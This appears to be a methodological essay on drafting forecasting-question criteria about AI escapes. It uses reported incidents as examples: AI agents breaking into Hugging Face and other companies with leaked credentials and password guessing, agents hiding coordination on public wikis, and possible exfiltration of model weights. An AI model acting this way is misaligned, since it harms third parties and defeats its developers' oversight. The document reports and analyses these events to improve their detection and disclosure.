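Treating an unsettled fact as not established makes a NO more likely. This is reasonable if both sides have produced evidence. It would be a bad rule if a developer could create a conflict just by calling a report "inaccurate", so the text deals with bare denials separately.

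### How existing questions name their sources

A 2020 template from Metaculus's pandemic site includes the instruction to "specify Primary and Secondary sources for resolution, with links". Its example question, about how many people will file for unemployment in the United States, resolves using Bureau of Labor Statistics data, or a New York Times article if those data become unavailable. If the criteria are not clearly met, the question resolves as ambiguous.

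In this template, the "primary" source is the one to consult first, whether or not it has direct knowledge. For unemployment figures, the first source consulted also has direct knowledge, but a drafter who writes "primary source: Reuters" has used the template correctly and still put second-hand evidence first. It is safer to define the word.

The template is also written for sources that already exist when the question opens. Metaculus prefers data that a reliable publisher releases regularly, and asks question writers to name alternatives in case the source disappears. Nobody publishes a monthly count of AI escapes, so the writer of an escape question can't link to the document that will decide it and has to name kinds of document instead. The fallback must also apply when a source never appears, which is more likely than a source going offline.

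Polymarket's usual formula combines official information with a consensus of credible reporting. Accrue's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?* uses the full formula, with official information from US government sources as the primary resolution source, but "a wide consensus of credible reporting will also be used". This works for criminal charges because an indictment normally leaves an official record and newspapers will report the same thing.

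The formula works less well for an escape. It is unclear whether a company's blog counts as "official", and the text doesn't specify what happens if the official account and the newspapers disagree. A consensus among reports also adds almost no evidence when they share a source. If three reporters investigate separately and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. But if all three summarise the same passage, as with ROME, an error in that passage will appear in all their stories. A drafter who likes the formula should at least count reports that rest on the same document as one source.

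Vague source rules are especially risky where token holders vote on how a question resolves. Astral Codex Ten explains that voters on the losing side lose some of their tokens to the winners, so each voter tries to predict how the others will vote. Usually the obvious choice is the correct one. But if the headlines agree on one answer and a footnote shows that another is correct, a voter who has read the footnote may still vote with the headlines. Rules that name the deciding document give voters more reason to expect that others will follow it.

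The Manifold market built on the MIT AI Risk Initiative is much stricter. It accepts only an official report from a government, regulator, law-enforcement or security agency, or international organisation, or coverage by a major news organisation "clearly reporting those bodies' findings". A developer's own admission would not be enough, however detailed, nor would Hugging Face's disclosure, METR's investigation or any newspaper article based on them.

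This rule has some merit. Officials may be able to demand records that a company would never publish, and the market's 2045 deadline gives them plenty of time. The market also concerns access to things like power grids and weapons designs, which a government would probably investigate. But the rule would work poorly in a general escape question, because companies supplied the facts in the best-documented cases. It would accept AISI's report on its own tests, because AISI is a government body, and reject OpenAI's report on a far more serious break-in.

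The rule also encourages people to look for anything with an official logo, but an official web address doesn't make a page a primary source. *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is on the OECD's website. Like the OECD's entry on the Hugging Face break-in, it has an AI-generated summary and a notice that it isn't the organisation's official view. Its explanation of why it counts as an incident discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit, deleted emails, cloud outages and AI toys instead of the mining, apparently because the software was classifying a news article that covered several stories.

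Manifold's market on stolen model weights, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of*, has the opposite rule. It resolves YES only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses an attack and believes that somebody stole model weights. The title matches this rule, since the question is about what a lab will announce.

Manifold's *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated without help* is about an AI agent that people run on their own machines. It accepts "credible security research or official documentation", and its list of possible sources includes work by security firms and independent researchers. That is appropriate because when thousands of people run their own copies, an outside researcher may have the most direct evidence. But the list is unranked, and the words "may include" allow other sources. The self-replication question that Manifold copied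 from Metaculus gives the resolver even more freedom, because its only guidance on sources is the phrase "according to credible sources".

The table shows which documents would satisfy each rule, leaving aside every other condition in those markets.

| Source rule | OpenAI's statement | Hugging Face's disclosure | AISI's report | A newspaper's own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official bodies only (MIT-based market) | No | No | Yes | No |
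| Named developers only (model weights market) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Official information plus consensus (Polymarket's formula) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if any government counts | Only with a consensus |
| "Credible sources" (self-replication question) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |

Hugging Face's disclosure fails under both of the strict rules, although it was the first public evidence of the most important case.

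### Objections to relying on primary sources

People who write primary sources usually have a stake in how the event is described. A developer may want to look careful, or to make its models look powerful. A hacked company may want its attacker to seem very sophisticated. Willison found 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the Hugging Face break-in, and expected some people to dismiss it as a stunt. He argued that Hugging Face would now have to be part of the conspiracy.

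Details published later strengthen that answer. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI's report adds that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies have different interests and found matching evidence in separate records, which is more convincing than a long report by either of them. The criteria don't need to require such a match, but a resolver should look for one when a party's motives are in doubt.

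Authors also revise their documents. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) referred to a "pre-release model". A week later it added that this was an internal research prototype, never intended for release, and that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The first change would matter to a question about models that a developer plans to sell, and the second to a question that counts affected organisations. OpenAI dated its additions and put them above the original text, so a reader can see what changed. Not every company will do this, so question writers can ask the resolver to save a copy of each document used, and to check archived versions if an author seems to have made an unmarked change.

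The most practical objection is that nobody will read the documents. OpenAI's report and METR's 91 pages come to 128 pages. An administrator who gave them the 15 minutes that Metaculus normally allows would have about seven seconds a page. The answer is to make somebody else find the passages:

> Anyone who proposes a YES should name their source documents and quote the passage that establishes each condition. The resolver checks those passages in the original documents, along with any passages that others cite as counterevidence.

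The people with money or points at stake then do most of the searching, and both sides have reasons to search. The resolver still has to open the original source, because an AI-written summary is not a safe substitute, as the OECD's entry on ROME shows.

### When no primary source exists

Sometimes the developer and the affected organisation publish nothing. The resolver could then answer NO, wait until the deadline, or move down the ranking. Answering NO straight away rewards silence, and waiting leads to the same NO unless somebody eventually publishes. Moving down the ranking is usually better:

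If no higher-ranked source covers an event, or a fact the criteria require, the resolver uses the next source on the list. A party's silence does not count as an admission or a denial.

The second sentence prevents people from reading too much into an unanswered email. Axios and The Block both asked Alibaba about ROME and received no immediate reply, which isn't evidence for or against the paper's accuracy.

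With this rule the resolver may eventually reach ordinary news reports, including some of the stories that the hierarchy was meant to keep out. But investigative reporting has evidential value of its own. A journalist with leaked logs knows more than a company's press office has admitted, and may be the only person willing to publish. If Anthropic had kept quiet about the break-ins that their victims hadn't noticed, a leak might have been the only way for the public to find out. The criteria should let such reporting count, under conditions that a rewritten press story can't meet:

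> If no primary source covers an event, a news organisation's own reporting can establish it. Its journalists must have examined records of the event or interviewed at least two people with direct knowledge of it, and must have asked the developer and the system's owner for comment. The report must also establish that the owner had not offered the system as a target. Stories that repeat another outlet's reporting do not count as further evidence. If a news organisation publishes authentic records in full, they count as documents by whoever wrote them.

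The invented story about the outside server fails immediately because the testing firm had published its set-up, which is a primary source. Even if the firm had published nothing, a reporter who checked who owned the second machine would have found that it belonged to the testers.

The last sentence covers cases where a developer has published a reassuring account and a newspaper obtains the internal report. That report then counts as the developer's own technical document, and the conflict rule applies. Without that sentence, the existence of a vague public statement could be enough to exclude better evidence.

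These conditions would still let some mistakes through. Two employees can share the same misunderstanding, and a reporter may not recognise a simulated network in a log. Whether the clause is worth including depends on how likely an escape is. Suppose the clause reduces the chance of a false NO by ten percentage points when a real escape has happened, and raises the chance of a false YES by one point when none has. If the true probability of an escape is p, the clause prevents more errors than it causes when 0.10p is greater than 0.01(1 − p), or when p is above about 9%. These error rates are guesses, but they suggest that a drafter could leave the clause out of a question about a remote possibility and should probably include it in one about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

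## Requiring confirmation by the developer or an independent party

A source hierarchy lets the resolver use the best evidence available, even if that is only a newspaper's own investigation. With a confirmation requirement added, the question can't resolve YES until a specified kind of party has affirmed the facts, however good the evidence looks.

An incident at Meta shows how a confirmation requirement differs from a source hierarchy. On August 5, 2026, the news site The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unidentified company and altered its internal systems. According to Reuters, Meta and its outside tester, Irregular, then confirmed that an incident had occurred. The Information's report might have been enough under a source hierarchy alone, depending on what its journalists had seen. If the question had also required confirmation, the resolver would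 have had to wait for Meta or Irregular.

Meta also confirmed less than The Information had reported. In the statement Reuters quotes, Meta acknowledged that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, but not that it had altered anything. NPR (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give more details. So a question that required damage would still have lacked confirmation. The criteria should require confirmation of each fact they depend on, not just of "the incident".

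### One party or two

The simplest rule is that the developer must confirm. This gives the developer a veto, which it can use just by keeping quiet.

Google waited about two months to disclose three intrusions by its models. Willison wrote in September that Google had known about them since July, but disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal got in touch. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system, and in the other two it used credentials from a public repository. Google said the cases didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped when it realised the companies were real. That policy may be reasonable for a company, but it is a poor basis for a question about whether such intrusions happen.

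A question could require confirmation from both the owner of the system, who can tell that somebody got in, and the developer, who can tell which model it was. This looks safer than relying on one party, but it can exclude real events. The Hugging Face break-in would count because both companies published statements. The Meta incident would resolve NO, although Meta admitted the break-in, because Meta didn't name the victim and no victim is known to have come forward.

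One party should normally be enough if it is admitting something that it would rather not. A statement that flatters the company or embarrasses a rival deserves less trust. A clause can reflect this:

> The question resolves YES only if the developer, the owner of a system that the AI entered, whoever ran the test, or an independent investigator has publicly confirmed each fact the criteria require. Different parties may confirm different facts. A company's statement about a competitor's AI system does not count unless the company owns a system that the AI entered.

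This clause overrides any rule that lets investigative reporting establish the facts when no primary source exists. A drafter who wants to keep that rule has to add such reporting to the clause's list of accepted sources of confirmation.

### Facts instead of labels

The confirming party should have to affirm what happened, not call it an "escape".

People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether to call an incident an escape. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* uses the word for both companies' models. NPR's reporter said that Meta's model had got out through human error and had not escaped "the way we commonly think of it". Irregular told NPR that the Meta incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's, so by the reporter's reasoning Anthropic's models hadn't escaped either.

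OpenAI's statement of July 21 describes how the models found an unknown flaw, exploited it and reached the open internet, but it doesn't contain the word "escape". A question that required OpenAI to confirm an escape could have stayed open after OpenAI had admitted every element of one. OpenAI was willing to use strong language, since it called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

A label can also produce a false YES. If an executive remarks on a podcast that a model "escaped" during a simulated exercise, the developer has used the required word about something that never left the laboratory. The criteria can deal with both problems:

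> The party does not have to call the event an escape, a breach or a loss of control. Using one of these terms does not confirm any fact.

Manifold's market based on the MIT AI Risk Initiative also accepts equivalents of its required label, such as "major intrusion". This helps somewhat, but the resolver then has to decide whether a phrase like "notable security event" is equivalent.

Comparison to earlier incidents is another weak form of confirmation. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Those instances included one in which models broke through a barrier and several in which somebody had left a connection open, so the remark alone is not enough to tell which kind Meta meant.

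### Degrees of independence

OpenAI brought in three outside organisations after the Hugging Face break-in. All three could be called independent, but their arrangements with OpenAI were quite different from one another.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, was the least independent. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with advisers including CrowdStrike "to validate our understanding". The OpenAI technical report lists the firm among experts "retained to assist counsel", so it was helping OpenAI's lawyers. Both statements come from OpenAI and describe what it hired CrowdStrike to do, not what CrowdStrike concluded, so they don't provide a second confirmation.

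METR and Redwood Research were unpaid and published under their own names. OpenAI could redact material, but not the scope and terms of their work. METR edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Six of the investigation's seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed earlier for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

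The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough material. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check on the transcripts, but OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board.

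Another group worked without OpenAI's help. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (September 2026) is by three people from the start-up Parse and several co-authors, including one at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They found chains of shortened links that the agents had left on the public internet, and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from them. They informed OpenAI the day before publication. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in its own investigation. The group depended on OpenAI much less than METR did, but it could see only what the agents had left in public, and finding a script doesn't prove that it worked.

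A source's independence can also change over time. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it relied on its own records. OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem and gave the company access to its cybersecurity programme, so a resolver looking for separate evidence should prefer the July 16 announcement for whatever it covers.

For the criteria, a definition of independence might read:

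> An investigator is independent if the developer did not pay for the investigation and the investigator published the findings under its own name. Free use of the developer's systems or models does not count as payment. The investigator must disclose what evidence it examined and whether the developer could change or remove any of the text. The investigator can confirm only facts it examined.

Based on what OpenAI has published, CrowdStrike would fail this test. METR would pass only for the agents' behaviour, because the agreed scope did not include the extent of the security compromise.

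The definition's last sentence is needed for officials too. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive two days after the company's disclosure. The letter describes the incident in some detail, but its footnotes cite Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC (Blunt Rochester, 2026). A rule that accepted confirmation by "a government official" could count this letter as new evidence, even though it summarizes news reports.

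### How existing questions word it

Manifold's *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* asks whether models will be able to "replicate and survive in the wild". The phrase comes from an interview in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that models might reach this level between 2025 and 2028. The market resolves YES if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claims that models have sufficiently met the condition. They don't have to provide evidence or describe a test. One trader commented that the clause about Amodei was "the only reason I'm not betting it down to zero". That trader was betting mostly on what Amodei might say, and Amodei had a reason to defend his own prediction.

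A question about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, specifies much more carefully which facts must be confirmed. *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic* (2026) accepts confirmation from five developers and four named auditors, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute. The confirming party must state explicitly that the model underperformed intentionally or strategically. A report of "scheming" doesn't count unless the specific action was underperformance. The question has two weaknesses: its title mentions only a lab, so a reader wouldn't expect an auditor's report to be enough, and it allows "credible private confirmation" if it is unambiguous.

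Private confirmation would help when a company will talk to a resolver but not to the public. However, forecasters can't check a private message, and people who hear about it early can profit from it. If a drafter allows private confirmation at all, the resolver should have to publish the organisation's name and the facts it affirmed, which makes the confirmation largely public.

Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* sets different requirements depending on who makes the attribution. An attribution by a listed government is enough alone. A statement by the victim or a report by a major security firm needs corroboration from a large news outlet. An investigation by journalists needs several independent sources, technical details and on-the-record statements.

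The tiers are sensible, but the corroboration is weaker than it sounds. If a developer announced that someone had stolen its weights, Reuters would report the announcement, but that report would add no evidence beyond the developer's word. Under the market's rules, a denial by the victim also "weighs heavily against Yes resolution". The victim may well know best whether a theft occurred, but it may also have the most to lose by admitting it, so a bare denial shouldn't carry that much weight.

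The other Manifold market on stolen weights depends entirely on the victim, which must disclose a cyberattack and say it "believes" somebody stole its weights. "Believes" helps because a company may never be certain. "Cyberattack" and "stolen" fit an escape less well. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, its developer might call this an alignment incident, and traders would argue about whether anyone had attacked the company.

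A Metaculus question asks whether it will be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July 2026 incident "exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights." By September 9, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. The title doesn't specify who has to confirm it, but whether the weights left OpenAI's systems is at least a question of fact.

There is little public evidence on whether the agents copied the research model's weights. OpenAI locked down the weights and moved them to restricted storage only after the incident, so those steps don't settle the question. METR couldn't settle it either, because its investigation excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

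*…but have the weights left the server?*, an essay on Substack, argues that OpenAI should have to produce enough evidence to convince independent experts that no copy is running elsewhere. Its author doesn't think a copy is very likely, but objects to treating the incident as over when nobody has ruled one out. A commenter replied that a large model needs so much memory that the hardware's owner would probably notice it running. That is a fair point about a running copy, but a stored one would be much easier to miss.

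Confirming a theft is also easier than ruling one out. A single copy found on an outside server would be close to conclusive, whereas showing that no copy was made requires complete and trustworthy logs. If the logs are incomplete, the Metaculus question will probably resolve NO whether or not a theft occurred.

### Why companies confirm, and why they don't

A company that admits a break-in exposes itself to lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and awkward questions. Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta contains 18 questions. She asked for complete transcripts of the relevant runs, a time-stamped account of the incident, and the names of any federal agencies that Meta had told. She also asked whether any Meta model had gained unauthorised access before and, if so, why Meta hadn't disclosed it. Any company considering voluntary disclosure can expect similar questions.

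Developers also have reasons to disclose incidents. Meta confirmed its incident after journalists had the story, when silence would have looked worse. A competitor's earlier admission probably helps too. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and Meta could present its case as similar to ones the public already knew about. But this effect is limited, since Google stayed silent while three competitors were disclosing.

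Publicity can even make an admission attractive. OpenAI's July 21 statement describes the models' cyber capabilities as "state-of-the-art", includes a chart of their performance, and encourages security teams to apply for access to them. NPR noted that Meta's statement came on the day Mark Zuckerberg announced a preview of the company's new coding agent, although The Information's report is a simpler explanation for the timing. This doesn't mean that OpenAI or Meta exaggerated, but a company may benefit from making its model sound formidable, so the criteria should disregard adjectives such as "state-of-the-art".

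For a question about an actual break-in, the greater risk is that the developer stays silent, because the victim may sue. The developer is more likely to exaggerate when the question is about capability, such as whether models could survive in the wild.

### From the event to a YES

A real escape produces a correct YES only if somebody detects it, the facts become public and the required party confirms them before the deadline. Take some purely illustrative figures. The chance of an escape is 30%. If one happens, there's an 80% chance that somebody detects it. If they do, there's a 70% chance that it becomes public, and then an 80% chance of confirmation in time. The chance of a correct YES is

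0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 13.4%.

A question that needs only disclosure skips the last step, which gives 16.8%. Requiring confirmation therefore costs 3.4 percentage points of correct YES outcomes.

Requiring confirmation protects against misread tests. Suppose that when no real event has been disclosed, a loosely worded question has a 20% chance of resolving YES on a misreported experiment. Nothing is disclosed 83.2% of the time, so these errors add 16.6 percentage points to the chance of YES, bringing it to 33.4%. About half of the YES resolutions would then be based on misreported experiments. In 2.6 of the 16.6 points, an undisclosed escape has happened anyway, so YES is right by luck. If strict wording cuts the 20% to 1%, misread tests add only 0.8 points.

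The comparison depends heavily on the confirmation rate. In the table, a wrong answer is a YES when no escape happened or a NO when one did.

| Wording | YES on a disclosed escape | YES without an escape | NO despite an escape | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, disclosure only | 16.8% | 14.0% | 10.6% | 24.6% |
| Strict, 95% confirmed | 16.0% | 0.7% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| Strict, 80% confirmed | 13.4% | 0.7% | 16.4% | 17.1% |
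| Strict, 50% confirmed | 8.4% | 0.7% | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| Strict, 20% confirmed | 3.4% | 0.7% | 26.5% | 27.2% |

With these figures, strict wording gives fewer wrong answers than loose wording when the confirmation rate is above about 36%. At 20% it gives more, and is barely better than always resolving NO, which would be wrong 30% of the time.

A drafter can't do much about detection or disclosure, but the confirmation rate depends largely on who is allowed to confirm. Accepting confirmation from any one of several parties might raise the rate from 80% to 95%, which would be worth doing unless it also raised the chance of mistaking a test for a real escape from 1% to more than about 5%. Requiring confirmation from both the developer and an independent investigator would lower the rate. Few incidents have had an investigation like METR's, so a drafter who adds that condition may end up near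 the bottom of the table without noticing.

The rates also vary with the kind of escape. OpenAI could hardly have ignored a break-in that Hugging Face had already announced, whereas Google could withhold its three cases for months. Escapes by an AI system that was good at hiding its actions would be harder to detect, and those are the cases people worry about most. Strict questions will therefore tend to catch the conspicuous incidents.

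### What a low price doesn't show

In the 80% example, a well-calibrated forecaster should assign a probability of about 14% to the strict question. A reader who takes that figure as the chance of an escape would underestimate the chance by half.

A NO resolution is also weak evidence that no escape happened. With the same figures, it lowers the chance of an escape only from 30% to about 19%. Most of the remaining risk consists of escapes that nobody detected or disclosed.

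The 7% forecast on the Metaculus question has the same problem. It would fit a 10% chance that the agents took weights and a 70% chance of confirmation if they did, but it would also fit 35% and 20%. The forecast doesn't support the high confirmation rate that people assume when they cite it as evidence that the weights are safe, or the low rate they assume when they see it as a sign of a cover-up.

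Prices can also change without any change in the risk. On Manifold's market about stolen weights, which stood at 41% around May 2026, one trading bot bet NO partly because companies "have every incentive to downplay or not disclose breaches". If a developer promised to publish every security incident, that argument would weaken and the price might rise, even though the developer's weights were no easier to steal.

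Platforms could run two questions with the same definition of an escape, one that requires only disclosure of the facts and one that also requires confirmation. If tests are rarely mistaken for escapes, dividing the second price by the first gives a rough estimate of how often disclosed escapes are confirmed. Neither price would account for escapes that nobody discloses.

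## Setting the deadline and the waiting period

Some escapes become public only after a question resolves, so the dates in the criteria affect how many events the question misses. Many drafts have only one date, as in "Will an AI system break into another organisation's computers by December 31, 2027?" That date ends both the event window, in which the event must happen, and the disclosure window, in which evidence must become public. It also leaves no time for a settling period, in which corrections could arrive.

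### What goes wrong with a single date

An event just before the deadline may not become public until after it. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on July 25, 2026, and AISI published its account on August 4. A question with a single date of July 31 would have closed after AISI stopped the tests but before anyone outside knew about them.

If a report appears on the last day, the resolver has to accept or reject it before anyone has had time to correct it.

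A question with a single date can also resolve on old events. The 2024 Metaculus title asks whether an AI system will "be reported to have" gained access. Read literally, this limits the date of the report but not the date of the event. If a question with this wording had opened in August 2026, it could have resolved YES on September 9, when Anthropic disclosed a break-in from January. Forecasters estimating the chance of a new break-in would have been scored on one that happened before the question opened.

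### The event window

The event window needs a start, an end and a rule for deciding when an event happened:

> The AI system must first gain access to the affected system between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC). If the sources give only a range of dates for that first access, the last date in the range counts. If they give no date, the date of the first public report counts.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why "the date of the incident" is too vague. On Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face wrote that it had "detected and responded to an intrusion" earlier that week. Fortune (2026) took this detection date as the date of the incident, while noting on July 24 that neither company had disclosed exactly when the attack took place. Hugging Face also wrote that the attacker had moved through its systems "over a weekend", so the intrusion must have started before that Monday.

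More precise dates came later. Hugging Face's technical timeline of July 27 puts the first action at 02:28 UTC on July 9, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI dates the compromise of the production infrastructure to July 11. Both dates can be right, because agents can probe a platform for days before they get in. A question window that opened on July 10 would have included the compromise but not the first action, which is why the sample text specifies when the AI first gained access.

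The rule about ranges is needed because companies often give only the month of an event. Using the last possible date puts every event in exactly one window, so the same break-in can't be counted twice or missed in a series of yearly questions.

### The disclosure window

The disclosure window should continue after the event window has ended:

> The question resolves NO unless public evidence establishes every condition by September 30, 2028. Evidence published after December 31, 2027, counts only if the event happened within the event window.

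This allows nine months after the last qualifying event. The table shows how long real events have taken to become public. Anthropic gave only the month for its incidents, so those delays are ranges.

| Event | Happened | Detected | Made public | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in: intrusion | July 11 | By July 13 | July 16 | 5 |
| Hugging Face break-in: OpenAI's models identified | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 | 10 |
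| Hugging Face break-in: OpenAI's full report | July 11 | – | August 26 | 46 |
| AISI's cyber tests | From July 25 | July 28 | August 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI's agents using leaked Hugging Face credentials in training | May 26 | Some of it in late May | August 26 | 92 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, earliest case | April | July 24 | July 30 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | September 9 | 221–251 |

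The September 9 date comes from Infosecurity Magazine.

Most of the delay in Anthropic's incidents came before anyone noticed them. The January break-in went undetected for 182 to 242 days, and Anthropic published it 9 to 39 days after finding it. Legal deadlines do little about such delays because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, they start only when a company knows about the incident. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). A drafter who matched the law with a 15-day disclosure window would have missed every case in the table that took months.

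In the May case, by contrast, an internal team at OpenAI saw some of the disallowed internet access at about the time it happened, but the dated account still took three months to appear.

### Why the real delays are longer

The table includes only events that have been disclosed. A break-in from January 2026 that was still secret in early December would already have a longer delay than any of them.

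A single announcement also ended several of these delays. Anthropic began its review on July 23 because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. If OpenAI had disclosed it in December, the April incidents might have stayed unknown for eight months instead of three or four. The delays of 91 to 120 days therefore depend partly on the timing of OpenAI's incident.

In another case the delay ended because outsiders found the evidence. OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone could edit, as a message board. Nolan reports that this lasted roughly two months, while SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* says three. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, but the story didn't come out until Reuters reported it on September 4. OpenAI then confirmed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they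 had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and didn't say when it had found out.

Six days later, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that the agents had used more than ten other undisclosed websites. This activity didn't amount to hacking, so it wouldn't count in a question about break-ins, but it suggests that a developer's silence is poor evidence that nothing happened.

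Future disclosure delays could be shorter. Anthropic has added monitors that halt a test or training run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16 with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. But both measures are recent and don't yet justify shortening the disclosure window.

### One incident, three resolution dates

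A question might ask whether an AI system gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computers between January 1 and January 31, 2026, and exclude tests only if every system the AI entered was simulated or offered as a target. Anthropic's January incident would qualify because an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator-level access to a third party's system, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports.

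| Resolution date | Days after the event window | What was public about January | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | 1 | Nothing | NO, wrongly |
| May 1 | 90 | Nothing | NO, wrongly |
| October 1 | 243 | Anthropic's account of September 9 | YES, correctly |

Waiting three more months, until May 1, made no difference because Anthropic hadn't started looking. A resolver on August 1 would also have answered NO, and with more confidence. By then Anthropic had done a large review that missed the January incident, and had reported that its earliest incidents dated to April, which looked like good evidence that nothing had happened in January.

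The same 20% forecast of the same event would get a Brier score of 0.04 under either of the earlier dates and a much worse 0.64 under October 1.

The October 1 date works only if the waiting period is short or can run past it. A 14-day wait from September 9 ends on September 23, but a 30-day wait ends on October 9. It's safer to make October 1 the deadline for disclosure and resolve the question when the waiting period ends.

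### Choosing the length of the disclosure window

The right length depends on the event window too, since something that happens early in a long window has more time to come out. Suppose the event window lasts W days, the disclosure window continues for another D days, and an event takes L days to become public. If the event is equally likely to happen on any day, the chance that it becomes public in time is

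(W + D − L) / W,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The table applies this to a delay of 105 days, like that of Anthropic's April incidents, and to one of 236 days, like that of its January incident.

| Extra days for disclosure | One-year window, 105-day delay | One-year window, 236-day delay | 30-day window, 105-day delay | 30-day window, 236-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
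| 0 | 71% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 96% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 180 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| 270 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Questions that cover a short period therefore need a longer waiting period than questions that cover a long one. A question about a single month that allows six more months for disclosure would still miss every event with the longer disclosure delay.

A nine-month waiting period is a sensible default because it covers everything in the table of real delays. For a window of a year or more, six months is a reasonable compromise if the platform wants an earlier answer. There's no good evidence for a longer period, although some escapes will surely take longer to emerge.

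Only a NO resolution has to wait until the disclosure window ends. If qualifying evidence appears in the second month, the question can resolve YES once the settling period is over.

If a platform wants an answer within weeks, it should ask about disclosure, for example "Will anyone publicly disclose an AI break-in during March 2027?" That question can resolve in early April, but its price estimates the chance of a disclosure, not of a break-in.

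### The settling period

> The question resolves YES 14 days after public evidence first establishes every condition, unless evidence published by then shows that a condition was not met. If a source disputes a required fact with evidence of its own, the resolver may extend the wait once, by 30 days. The wait may end after the disclosure deadline.

The waiting period starts when the evidence is complete, not when the first headline appears. For the Hugging Face break-in, that would normally be July 21, when OpenAI identified its models, so the question would have resolved on August 4.

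A fixed wait gives a misunderstood tester time to object. In the invented story about an AI that copied itself to an outside server, the testing firm could point out that it owned both machines, and the newspaper could correct its headline. A wait also catches changes that companies make to their own accounts:

| First account | What changed | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 9 | A research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several | 1 |
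| Anthropic, July 30 | The name of the evaluation in the Hugging Face case | 4 |
| Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI identified the models, which Hugging Face hadn't been able to do | 5 |
| OpenAI, July 21 | The "pre-release" model was never intended for release | 7 |
| Anthropic, July 30 | Anthropic no longer stood by its account of what Claude had believed | 41 |

A 14-day wait would have been enough for all but the last of these changes, which affects only questions that depend on a model's beliefs. The correction after one day could have changed the answer to a question that counted affected systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the agents' message board on August 5, which was one day after a 14-day wait would have ended. The discovery was important but had no bearing on whether a break-in had happened.

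These cases offer little guidance on outright retractions, because no company in them withdrew its claim that a break-in had occurred. Later accounts aren't always more accurate. In July, Anthropic wrote that a harmful software package had been available for roughly one hour. In a September post it gave the figure as about 90 minutes, then corrected that to less than an hour the next day.

Making every question wait for a full technical report would be excessive. OpenAI's report came 36 days after its first statement and added much detail, but the July 21 statement already contained the facts most criteria would require. The 30-day extension should therefore require a real dispute, not just a company's promise to publish more.

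### A market that waits six months

Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* has a much longer waiting period of six months after the first qualifying disclosure. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs. The question is about when the first model to reach that level finished training, not when its level was announced, so the wait allows time for an older model to turn out to have qualified earlier.

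The creator started the countdown in May 2025, after an announcement by Anthropic. If an older model had emerged during the wait, the market would have resolved based on that model's training date. The creator also treated Anthropic's announcement as provisional, because the company had left open the possibility that its model was only ASL-2. Neither happened, and the market resolved to "Other" on November 24, as the creator had said it would.

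A similar wait would have been very useful for a question about the date of the first AI break-in into another organisation's systems. Suppose the first qualifying disclosure was OpenAI's on July 21, 2026:

- On July 21, the earliest known break-in was from July.
- On July 30, Anthropic's disclosure moved it to April.
- On September 9, Anthropic's further disclosure moved it to January.

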